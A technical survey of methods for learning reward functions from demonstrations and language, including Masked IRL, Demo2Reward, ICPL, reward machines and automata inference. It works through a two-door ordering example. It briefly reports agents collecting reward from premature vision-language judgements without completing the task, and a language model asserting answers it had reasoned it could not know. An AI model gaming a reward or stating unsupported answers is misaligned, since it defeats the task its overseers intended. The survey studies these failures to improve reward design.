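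### Turning an instruction into a mask

Hwang and colleagues work with a robot arm that delivers a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. If a demonstration curves around the laptop, the path alone doesn't show whether the demonstrator wanted to protect the laptop or stay close to the person. Adding the instruction "stay away from the laptop" resolves the ambiguity.

The state is a list of 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the gripper, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of these numbers, then writes a mask that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, a good mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

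The reward network r(s | ℓ) takes a state s and an instruction ℓ. Its training combines maximum-entropy IRL, which ELEMENTAL also uses, with a penalty for depending on irrelevant numbers:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) |.

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after adding random noise between 0 and 1 to only that number. Training minimises L_IRL + λ·L_mask, with λ set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

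If the reward were a weighted sum of the 19 numbers, noise in an irrelevant number with weight wⱼ would change the reward by |wⱼ|/2 on average, adding that amount to the penalty in every state. The network would therefore use the number only if doing so improved the fit to the demonstrations enough to make up for the penalty.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. Each feature can be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one where every feature is irrelevant. They measured how often the learned reward agreed with the true one about which of two new trajectories was better, so guessing would score 50%. Masked IRL matched the same network without a mask or beat it by up to 15%. The unmasked network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do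 equally well.

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Each learned reward then scored a set of test trajectories, and the highest-scoring one was compared with the best available. On preferences outside the training set, the gap between the two was 44.8% smaller for Masked IRL than for the unmasked network, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

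These are good results for learning from little data, but no agent trained on the rewards in either experiment. The learned reward only had to rank existing trajectories, which in simulation were all shortest paths with added noise. Like separation accuracy, this ranking test doesn't show whether an agent could find unusual behaviour that the reward overrates.

### When the mask is wrong

A mask can keep an irrelevant number, in which case the network may learn accidental patterns from it, or drop a relevant one, which trains the network to ignore something the person cares about. *Precision* is the share of kept numbers that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps.

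| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away" or "Laptop") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |

These figures cover six simple preferences with one relevant feature each. Masks are probably less accurate for instructions that combine several features.

The penalty tolerates mask errors better than setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. If a mask drops a relevant number, zeroing removes it from the network's input, and more demonstrations can't correct the error. With GPT-4o's masks, zeroing performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. With the same masks, Masked IRL still outperformed the unmasked network, because strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

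To clarify an ambiguous instruction, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask which fuller instruction would explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the arm goes around the laptop when it could have gone over it, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop". GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

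Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the unmasked network with ambiguous instructions. This gap combines the effects of the mask and the clarification. It is also somewhat inflated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers, which can only be identified by someone who already knows the right instructions.

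The comparison with the shortest path suits the two-door example because the corridor recording that starts in cell 4 contains a detour. Given the vague instruction "open the doors" along with the recorded route and the shortest one, GPT-5 might well conclude that the red door must be opened first. The published prompt would need changes, since its examples are all about staying near or away from objects.

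"Open both doors" and "open the red door first" produce the same mask because both depend on whether each door is open, so the mask can't convey the order. It could still help by marking the agent's direction as irrelevant, which would discourage a reward like FacingBlue. The network would have to learn the order from the instruction, which it also receives, and from detours in the demonstrations. It scores one state at a time, so it could represent the order only if the doors stay open.

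### Rewriting the instruction to fit the recordings

Demo2Reward addresses a different problem. Vision-language models often reward a task before it is finished. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a robot had to place a toy monkey on a towel, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave the full score while the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, an agent trained on such rewards to fit a nut onto a peg collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

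The reward model is Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that receives five frames of an attempt and an instruction, and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. Demo2Reward leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better instruction:

1. Record three successful demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot. A person marks each step as finished or not yet finished.
2. Cut each demonstration off after every step, so that a recording of 100 steps becomes 100 clips. Each clip takes the label of its last step.
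3. Show a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the reward model misjudged. Ask for a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if its score on the clips is higher, and repeat 100 times.

The search runs ten times and keeps the best result. The score is

(share of unfinished clips judged 0) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips judged 1).

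The small weight heavily penalises false positives. An instruction that leads the model to answer 0 every time scores 1.00, while one that leads it to recognise every success, but with a false positive rate of 2%, scores 0.99.

The table shows the effect on four tasks, measured on the same clips that the search used.

| Task | False positives, before → after (%) | Successes recognised, before → after (%) |
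|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in its container | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |
| Fitting a square nut | 1.4 → 0 | 33.3 → 6.7 |

On the last task, the new instruction misses 93% of the successful clips, but agents trained with it did better than agents trained with the original.

Policy success is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on those clips. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% over other rewards from vision-language models. Training on the true reward produced peak success rates of 60% to 80%, and Demo2Reward came close on some tasks. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, it matched the true reward and beat the original instruction by 20% after about 100 episodes, but this was one task with three runs. The reward model from Lee and colleagues' RoboReward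 had ranked highly at scoring videos of real robots but failed to train a useful policy in these simulations. The researchers suspect that it doesn't transfer well from real to simulated scenes.

### What successful recordings leave out

Demo2Reward uses the unfinished parts of successful attempts as negative examples, so it doesn't need failed attempts. This works well for catching rewards given too early, but none of the negative examples show a task finished in the wrong way.

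As a result, the rewritten instruction can drift from the task. One simulated task is to grasp a cover and close a box with it. One of the three instructions that Demo2Reward produced for this task defines success as the gripper having lifted the box off the table with a green dot visible on top, and doesn't mention the cover. Agents trained with it did about as well as those trained with the other two, so it evidently picks out something useful. The researchers think such wording reflects how the model perceives the scene, since another instruction calls a blue stick red. An instruction in plain English may therefore be harder to check than code, because a reader can't be sure what the model takes "the box" to be.

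The two-door task has a similar risk, because Demo2Reward could remove a condition that the person stated explicitly. Suppose the original instruction is "open the red door, then the blue door". In clips of successful demonstrations, the task is finished exactly when both doors are open. The instruction "answer 1 if both doors are open in the last frame" could therefore get a perfect score, and keeping the word "then" would not improve it. The rewriting prompt even discourages keeping it, by advising against criteria that depend on exact trajectories. Several of the published instructions tell the model to ignore intermediate frames.

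Adding one failed attempt in the wrong order should prevent this. Splitting it into clips would produce a negative one for every step after the second door opened, and the score heavily penalizes false positives.

Even if "then" is kept, the frames given to the reward model may not show which door opened first. In the simulated experiments, the model gave its reward at the end of a fixed-length episode, which lasted 100 steps in some tasks. Five frames spaced evenly over 100 steps are about 25 steps apart. If the expert opens the doors at steps 5 and 11, the first frame shows both doors shut and the second shows both open, just as they would if the agent had opened the doors in the opposite order.

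When a video doesn't show which of two actions came first, a careful model would answer that it can't tell. *EvOrderBench*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests this with real videos from which the researchers removed the frames that show the order. It reports that the best open-weight models were nearly as accurate as closed ones when the frames showed the order. When they didn't, the best open-weight models declined to answer at most 83% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the closed models. Most open-weight models still named an order once they had seen one or both of the actions.

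Until recently, video models were weak at recognising the order of events. In *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) asked three models to match videos to descriptions that listed the same actions in different orders. Two did barely better than always giving the most common answer, and GPT-4o scored about half as high on eight-step videos as on short ones. *What Happens When* (2025) found that video models still often struggled with videos that contained several events. For a reward model in late 2026, choosing more frames around the moments when the doors open would probably help more than rewording the instruction.

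### Choosing between videos

In ICPL, GPT-4 writes six reward programs from a written task description and the simulator's code. The system trains an agent on each program, and a person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs behind those two videos, the values of their components during training, and a summary of how the winning programs have changed since the first round. It writes six new programs, and the process runs for five rounds. PROF also shows a language model one chosen and one rejected program, but it computes the ranking from recordings.

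Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues used the true task score instead of a person's judgment to select the best and worst programs, without showing the score to the language model. They then repeated five of the nine tasks with five volunteers. Each entry below is the best score from five runs, and higher is better.

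| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | 30 programs, no feedback | ICPL, true score chooses | ICPL, volunteers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold compared with older methods, which train a neural reward from scratch on preferences. But 30 programs written without preferences also beat those methods on all five tasks. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the task description, the simulator's code and GPT-4's prior training.

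The runs in the column without feedback had the same number of attempts as ICPL, so they provide the control that ELEMENTAL's experiments lacked. ICPL with the true score made clear gains over this control on Ant and the Shadow hand. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the smaller gains on the other tasks could be due to chance.

The evidence that real people's choices help is weaker. Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% over no feedback, but the Quadcopter task's 55% accounts for most of it, and the difference on that task is tiny compared with the variation between runs. The average improvement on the other four tasks is about 9%. The volunteers' runs also used GPT-4o, while the runs without feedback appear to have used the older GPT-4, so some of the gain may come from the newer model.

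A task with no obvious score better shows what a comparison can convey. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a person. Many programs produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a simple test of leaving the ground. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that attempted to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the later rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. In Yu, Tan and colleagues' 2024 preprint of *ICPL*, 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the final result to the best one produced without feedback. All 20 compared the same two videos, so the vote shows that this robot jumped more naturally, but not how reliably the method would produce such a result.

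### A comparison for the two doors

For the two-door task, the person would choose a video in which the red door opens first over one in which the blue door does. They wouldn't have to think of the wrong order in advance, because it would appear in videos of agents trained on reward programs that ignore order.

The person's choice is informative only if the videos differ. If each of the six agents had a 10% chance of opening the red door first, at least one would do so in about 47% of rounds (1 − 0.9⁶). In the other rounds, the person would have to choose among six agents that all made the same mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on how varied the first programs are.

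ICPL's programs have the same limit as Masked IRL's network. If the doors spring shut, a program can't represent the order in which they opened unless the simulator already records which one opened. The prompt allows a program to use only variables that exist in the environment, and the example in the prompt is a function that stores nothing between calls.

The language model also has to infer why the person preferred one video, since it receives the programs and their training statistics but not the videos or a reason. Suppose both programs ignore the order in which the doors are opened, and the preferred agent opened the red door first by chance. The model would then look for the explanation in some other difference between the programs, such as the size of a bonus. Yu and colleagues suggest letting people explain their choices in words. An explanation such as "the other one opened the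 blue door first" would give the model the reason directly.

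## Writing the order down: automata and reward machines

If the red door must come first, the reward has to encode that order. Ordinary code can store the order in any variable, whereas a finite automaton lists every stage of the task and every transition between stages.

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the start. It takes in a sequence of symbols one at a time, and a fixed rule determines the next node from the current node and symbol. Some nodes are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of them. (Most papers call the nodes "states", which are easy to confuse with the states of the environment.) A reward machine works the same way but attaches a reward to each transition instead of accepting or rejecting. The symbols come from a *labelling function*, which turns what happens in the environment into events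 such as "the red door opens".

### A machine for two doors

This machine rewards opening the red door and then the blue one.

| Node | Stage | If red opens | If blue opens | If neither opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (start) | Nothing opened yet | Go to u1, reward 0 | Go to u3, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| u1 | Red opened, blue still to come | Stay, reward 0 | Go to u2, reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
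| u2 | Finished | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| u3 | Blue opened first | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

The reward machine becomes a DFA if we drop the rewards and make u2 the only accepting node. The next table shows the machine's steps along the two routes from cell 3 of the corridor.

| Action | Red first | Blue first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Walks, u0, reward 0 | Walks, u0, reward 0 |
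| 3 | Opens red, moves to u1, reward 0 | Opens blue, moves to u3, reward 0 |
| 4–7 | Walks, u1, reward 0 | Walks, u3, reward 0 |
| 8 | Opens blue, moves to u2, reward 1 | Opens red, stays in u3, reward 0 |

The returns are 0.43 and 0. The machine also works if the doors spring shut, because the current node records which door opened first.

The OrderAware program from the two-door example is the same machine written as code, with a stored variable that distinguishes u1 from u3. A computer can check the automaton exhaustively. An order-blind machine, which gives 1 when the second door opens, also has four nodes (neither door, red only, blue only, both). Running the two machines side by side gives at most 16 combinations of nodes, and a short search through them finds "blue, red", the shortest sequence on which the rewards differ. No general method can do this for arbitrary Python code.

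Drawing the machine also requires deciding what happens after a mistake. Here, an agent that opens the blue door first can no longer earn the reward. If the arrow for that mistake led from u0 back to u0, the agent could still earn the reward by opening the red door and then opening the blue one again. The early BabyAI checker is closer to this version, which allows another try. If the demonstrator never opens the blue door first, the demonstrations don't show which version is right.

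Researchers originally proposed reward machines as a format for people to write tasks in. In 2019, *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that a computer could learn them from an agent's experience. Unlike demonstrations, that experience includes the rewards the agent received.

### How many automata fit the recordings

Without the steps on which nothing happens, each attempt is a short list of doors, and every demonstration is "red, blue". The smallest automaton that fits the demonstrations alone has a single node and accepts everything, which is the constant reward again.

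Suppose random wandering adds three negative examples: no door, red alone and blue alone. The smallest automata that fit now have three nodes, and there are 54 of them. Nine accept "blue, red" and 45 reject it. A preference for small automata therefore doesn't determine whether that sequence should be accepted, although it often helps to rule out complicated explanations.

Most of the differences among the 54 don't matter in this corridor. If doors stay open once opened, only five lists are possible, and the examples already label four of them. The label for the fifth, "blue, red", has to come from another source.

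### Asking a language model about one sequence at a time

In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (February 2024) used a language model to supply such labels. They had first asked it for a whole automaton, but the structure it returned seemed random. They also chose not to have it write Python code to judge sequences, partly because the code might contain invented rules for cases that the task description didn't cover. Their system asks the model only whether a particular sequence satisfies the task, and the model has to end its answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

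The test task uses an 8 × 8 grid with four kinds of coloured tile. A robot must avoid lava and reach a charger, and if it gets wet it must dry off before charging. Wind pushes it down with probability 1/32 at each step. In one of the two demonstrations, the robot slips into water and detours to a drying tile. That detour is evidence of the drying rule, just as the corridor recording from cell 4 is evidence of the order of the doors.

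Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Find two of the smallest automata that fit the labelled sequences collected so far.
2. Pick a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, and ask the language model about it. Repeat until the budget of up to 32 questions runs out. (Some questions use random sequences instead.)
3. Work out how an agent would act if it were trying to satisfy the resulting automaton, and compare this with the demonstrations. Look for sequences whose labels, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
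4. Add those labels to the collection as conjectures and start again.

For example, suppose the current automaton requires only that the robot reach a charger. We would then expect the robot to take the shortcut through the lava, but in the demonstration it didn't. Labelling the shortcut as a failure explains this, and the next automaton has to reject it. The system can therefore get negative examples from a demonstration without anyone recording them.

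The search returns the automaton D with the lowest value of

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D),

where ξ is the demonstration, π_D is the policy of an agent that tries to satisfy D, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The first term is lower when the demonstration is what such an agent would probably do.

This score would favour the correct order in the corridor even if every recording started in cell 3, where both routes are equally long. An agent that only has to open both doors would choose each route with probability 1/2, so eight recordings with red first would have a probability of 1/256. An agent that has to open red first would produce them every time. With logarithms to base 2, that is a difference of 8 in the first term. The recordings count as evidence only because the score assumes that ties are broken at random. If the expert breaks ties in some fixed way, the earlier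 conclusion still holds that recordings from cell 3 can't reveal the order. For example, a scripted bot that always goes left when the routes are equal would produce the same eight recordings even if the order didn't matter.

### With and without language

The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023. When it was asked no questions, no run found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. More questions generally led to better scores. Many runs found exactly the true automaton, and others found variants nearly indistinguishable from it in that grid.

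The demonstrations were necessary too. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. In the most relevant test, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the drying rule from the prompt. This made little difference to the version of the search described above, apparently because the conjectured labels made up for the missing rule. This is some evidence that a detour can restore a condition that the instructions left out, but it comes from a single task, and the results are graphs of U rather than counts of how often runs found the drying rule.

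Most of the wrong answers came from cases the prompt didn't cover. When "unsure" wasn't an option, the model often reasoned that it couldn't tell and then answered yes or no anyway. These answers added rules to the automaton that neither the text nor the examples supported, and later rounds had to correct them. Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results, because the search could then skip the question and ask another.

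The choice of questions also affected how much damage wrong answers did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared their search with Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata, which asks about many sequences that make little difference to the task. Each such question is another chance for a wrong answer, and the algorithm's result often scored slightly worse than the true automaton. The algorithm also can't handle "unsure" answers, so the researchers counted them as "no".

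A printed transcript shows that some of the answers were shallow. Asked about a robot that charges and then gets wet, the model checked only that the robot had charged, and answered yes. Its answer didn't address the drying rule, whose wording leaves that case open. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for a robot that gets wet and then charges.

### Learning the machine from the expert's choices

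In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the reward machine without a language model or labels for success or failure. They look for cases where the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories.

In the corridor with doors that spring shut, an expert in cell 3 walks left if no door has been opened and right if the red one has. The cell is the same, so the difference must come from the expert's memory of the task. To state this exactly, let π(a | s, σ) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s after the sequence of events σ. If

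π(a | s, σ) ≠ π(a | s, σ′)

for some state and action, then σ and σ′ must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. Unlike the negative examples in GRACE, it doesn't mean that either history is bad behaviour. It only forbids the machine from treating the two histories as the same.

The search then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. For each pair of nodes and each event, one variable is true if the event leads from the first node to the second. Every event must lead from every node to exactly one node, and no forbidden pair may end in the same node. An optional constraint requires that repeating an event has no further effect. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution. Ordinary IRL then finds transition rewards that make the expert's behaviour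 optimal.

This method can recover the machine up to *policy equivalence*, meaning that the learned machine and the true one lead to the same optimal behaviour in that environment. The proof requires the following:

- The environment's dynamics and the labelling function are known.
- The expert follows a maximum-entropy policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability.
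- There is a known upper limit, u_max, on the number of nodes.
- The expert's action probabilities are known after every history of up to |S| · u_max² steps, where |S| is the number of states.

The last number comes from running the true machine and a candidate side by side. There are at most |S| · u_max² combinations of a state and one node from each machine, so any longer history repeats a combination, and the loop between the repeats can be cut out without changing where the history ends. In a 4 × 4 grid where the expert visits four rooms in a fixed order, the limit is 16 · 4² = 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough, and the solver found six machines, all of them the true one with its nodes renamed. When a hallway separated the rooms, the solver needed nine steps.

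*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version, also covers a simulated robot arm and data from experiments with mice.

### What the expert does after a mistake

The second assumption matters most for the order of the doors. Learning whether order matters requires comparing what the expert does after "red, blue" and after "blue, red". If red must come before blue and mistakes can be corrected, an expert who has opened blue and then red will go back to the blue door. If the order doesn't matter, the expert is finished after either sequence. A maximum-entropy expert occasionally opens the doors in the wrong order, so the comparison is possible with enough data. An optimal scripted bot never opens them in the wrong order, and its recordings stop as soon as it succeeds.

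The comparison also fails if the mistake can't be corrected. In the four-node machine above, an agent has no more reward to gain in either u2 or u3. It acts at random in both, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it succeeded.

Shehab and colleagues found this problem in a task where a robot stacks blocks in one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a third. After either success or failure, the robot acts at random. More than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour when up to four nodes were allowed, but only one did when the limit was three, counting machines that differ only in their node names as the same. The two-door machine can lose a node in the same way, by merging u2 and u3 into a single node for "nothing more to do". It would still give the right rewards, because the reward of 1 is attached to the transition from u1, but someone who checked only the final node couldn't tell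 whether the agent had succeeded.

### Learning the events as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, April 2026) drops the assumption that someone supplies the events, so the solver also has to decide which event each state represents. Each forbidden pair now consists of two sequences of raw states.

They tested this on two 4 × 4 grids. In one, a robot goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From the expert's behaviour after histories of up to nine steps, the solver identified which cells belonged to each location and recovered the true machine. It did the same for the four-room patrol. This is a strong result for such limited information, but the method requires the expert's exact action probabilities after each of those histories.

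The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers also developed a way to choose which ones to ask about. The method starts with the machines that fit short histories. It then looks for two longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same node and the other half send to different nodes. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the method discards every machine that sends them to the same node. The table compares the two approaches on the patrol task.

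| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Forbidden pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

In 96.6% of 30 trials, the chosen histories narrowed 1,152 candidate machines down to the true machine and its renamings within 13 steps, with up to 250 pairs checked for each added step. When the pairs were random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

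With a human expert, each of these checks would become a question about what to do next, such as "You have opened the blue door and then the red one. What now?" The answer "go back to the blue door" would show that the order matters. "Nothing" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the task is complete or that it has already failed. It would be simpler to ask whether the attempt succeeded, and the answer would show whether the order matters.

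### Taking the order from a sentence

The most practical current systems get the order from a written instruction. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) uses the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B to write a reward machine from a task description and to identify from images which events have occurred. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the list of events in advance, all 120 were correct. Asking for a whole automaton failed in the 2024 experiments but now usually works.

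The November 2026 study then trained agents on fixed sets of recordings without rewards. It used the expert-written machines here, so the success rates below don't include the effect of malformed machines. The middle column gives the best result from three methods without a reward machine: copying the recorded actions, and two kinds of reward from a vision-language model that judges the whole task.

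| Task | Best without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true event labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit six objects, with order fixed by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3D rooms: collect three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D rooms: collect six objects, with order fixed by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Robot arm: close a drawer and window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

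These are large gains on tasks where order matters. Errors in recognising events (last column) barely reduced success in the grid and the 3D rooms but nearly halved it on the locking task, where the model often misjudged whether the drawer and window were closed.

A single wrong label can do lasting damage in a reward machine. If the model wrongly reports that the blue door has opened, the two-door machine moves to u3 and never gives a reward again. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each node. Suppose the blue door really opens on 2% of steps, and the model reports it 90% of the time when it happens and 5% of the time when it doesn't. After one report from u0, the probability of being in u3 is

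0.02 · 0.9 / (0.02 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

The agent can therefore continue towards the red door. On the locking task, success was 0.16 when the system treated every label as correct and 0.53 when it used the probabilities. The method needs estimates of the model's error rates, which the researchers obtained from trajectories with correct labels.

The order here comes from the instructions, which contain phrases such as "then a green triangle" and "red objects before blue objects", and is not inferred from demonstrations. The recordings are used only to train the agent and estimate the error rates. If someone wrote "open both doors" and forgot to mention the order, the machine would not include it either.

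### An order that only guides learning

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, also ask a language model for the order of the sub-goals, but don't build an automaton. The model writes a function that assigns each state to a stage k, from 1 to the final stage K. At step t of an attempt with a time limit of T, the potential is

Φ = −(t/T) · (1/k),

and the system adds the usual potential-based shaping to the true reward for reaching the goal. Moving to a later stage therefore earns more than staying in the same one.

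In January 2026, Gu and colleagues reported tests of STO-RL and three rival methods, all learning from fixed recordings. On two simple grids, all four reached the goal every time, though STO-RL took fewer training iterations. In a U-shaped maze, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 47% for the best rival. In a larger maze, it succeeded in 55%, slightly less than the 58% for a method that copies actions towards sub-goals, but its routes were shorter on average. Sub-goals from four language models gave competitive results even when some led into dead ends. STO-RL has no way to correct wrong sub-goals.

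However, shaping can't force the agent to follow the order. The potential is zero at the start, so the total that shaping adds depends only on when the attempt ends and at which stage. Gu and colleagues prove that two successful attempts of the same length have the same return, whatever stages came in between. If the true reward is for having both doors open, opening them in reverse order also reaches the final stage and earns the same return in the same number of steps. This does no harm in a maze, where the walls force the agent through the rooms in order, but nothing in the two-door task forces the agent to open the doors in order.

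### The price of an explicit order

A reward machine is a good format for an order that somebody already knows. It is short, a computer can compare it with the alternatives, and the agent can use its nodes as memory. But no reward machine can distinguish orders that produce the same sequence of events. If the labelling function outputs "a door opens" without the colour, two orders that differ only in door colour both become "door, door".

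Sometimes the data show that the events are inadequate. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which faulty labels make two routes look identical, although one earns a reward and the other hits an obstacle and earns nothing. No reward machine can fit both, so the search fails, which exposes the fault. Demonstrations that all open the red door first never produce such a contradiction, because the labels "door, door" fit every one of them.

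Another option is to assume that an order nobody demonstrated is wrong. In *LATMOS*, Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025) use only successful recordings to train a neural network that works somewhat like an automaton. They create negative sequences by keeping the beginning of a recording and replacing the rest with random observations. If the possible events are nothing, red and blue, and the recording is "nothing, red, blue", keeping the first event leaves nine possible endings. One is "blue, red", the near-miss that a random agent almost never produces. Another is "red, blue", which gets a negative label even though it is correct.

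Zhan and colleagues accept some false labels because they expect wrong sequences to vastly outnumber right ones. That is reasonable for camera images but not for three events. Their method would probably learn the order of the doors, and in this case it would be right. In SortColors, the agent may move the balls in either order. If every recording happened to show the red ball being moved first, the method would treat moving the blue ball first as a failure.
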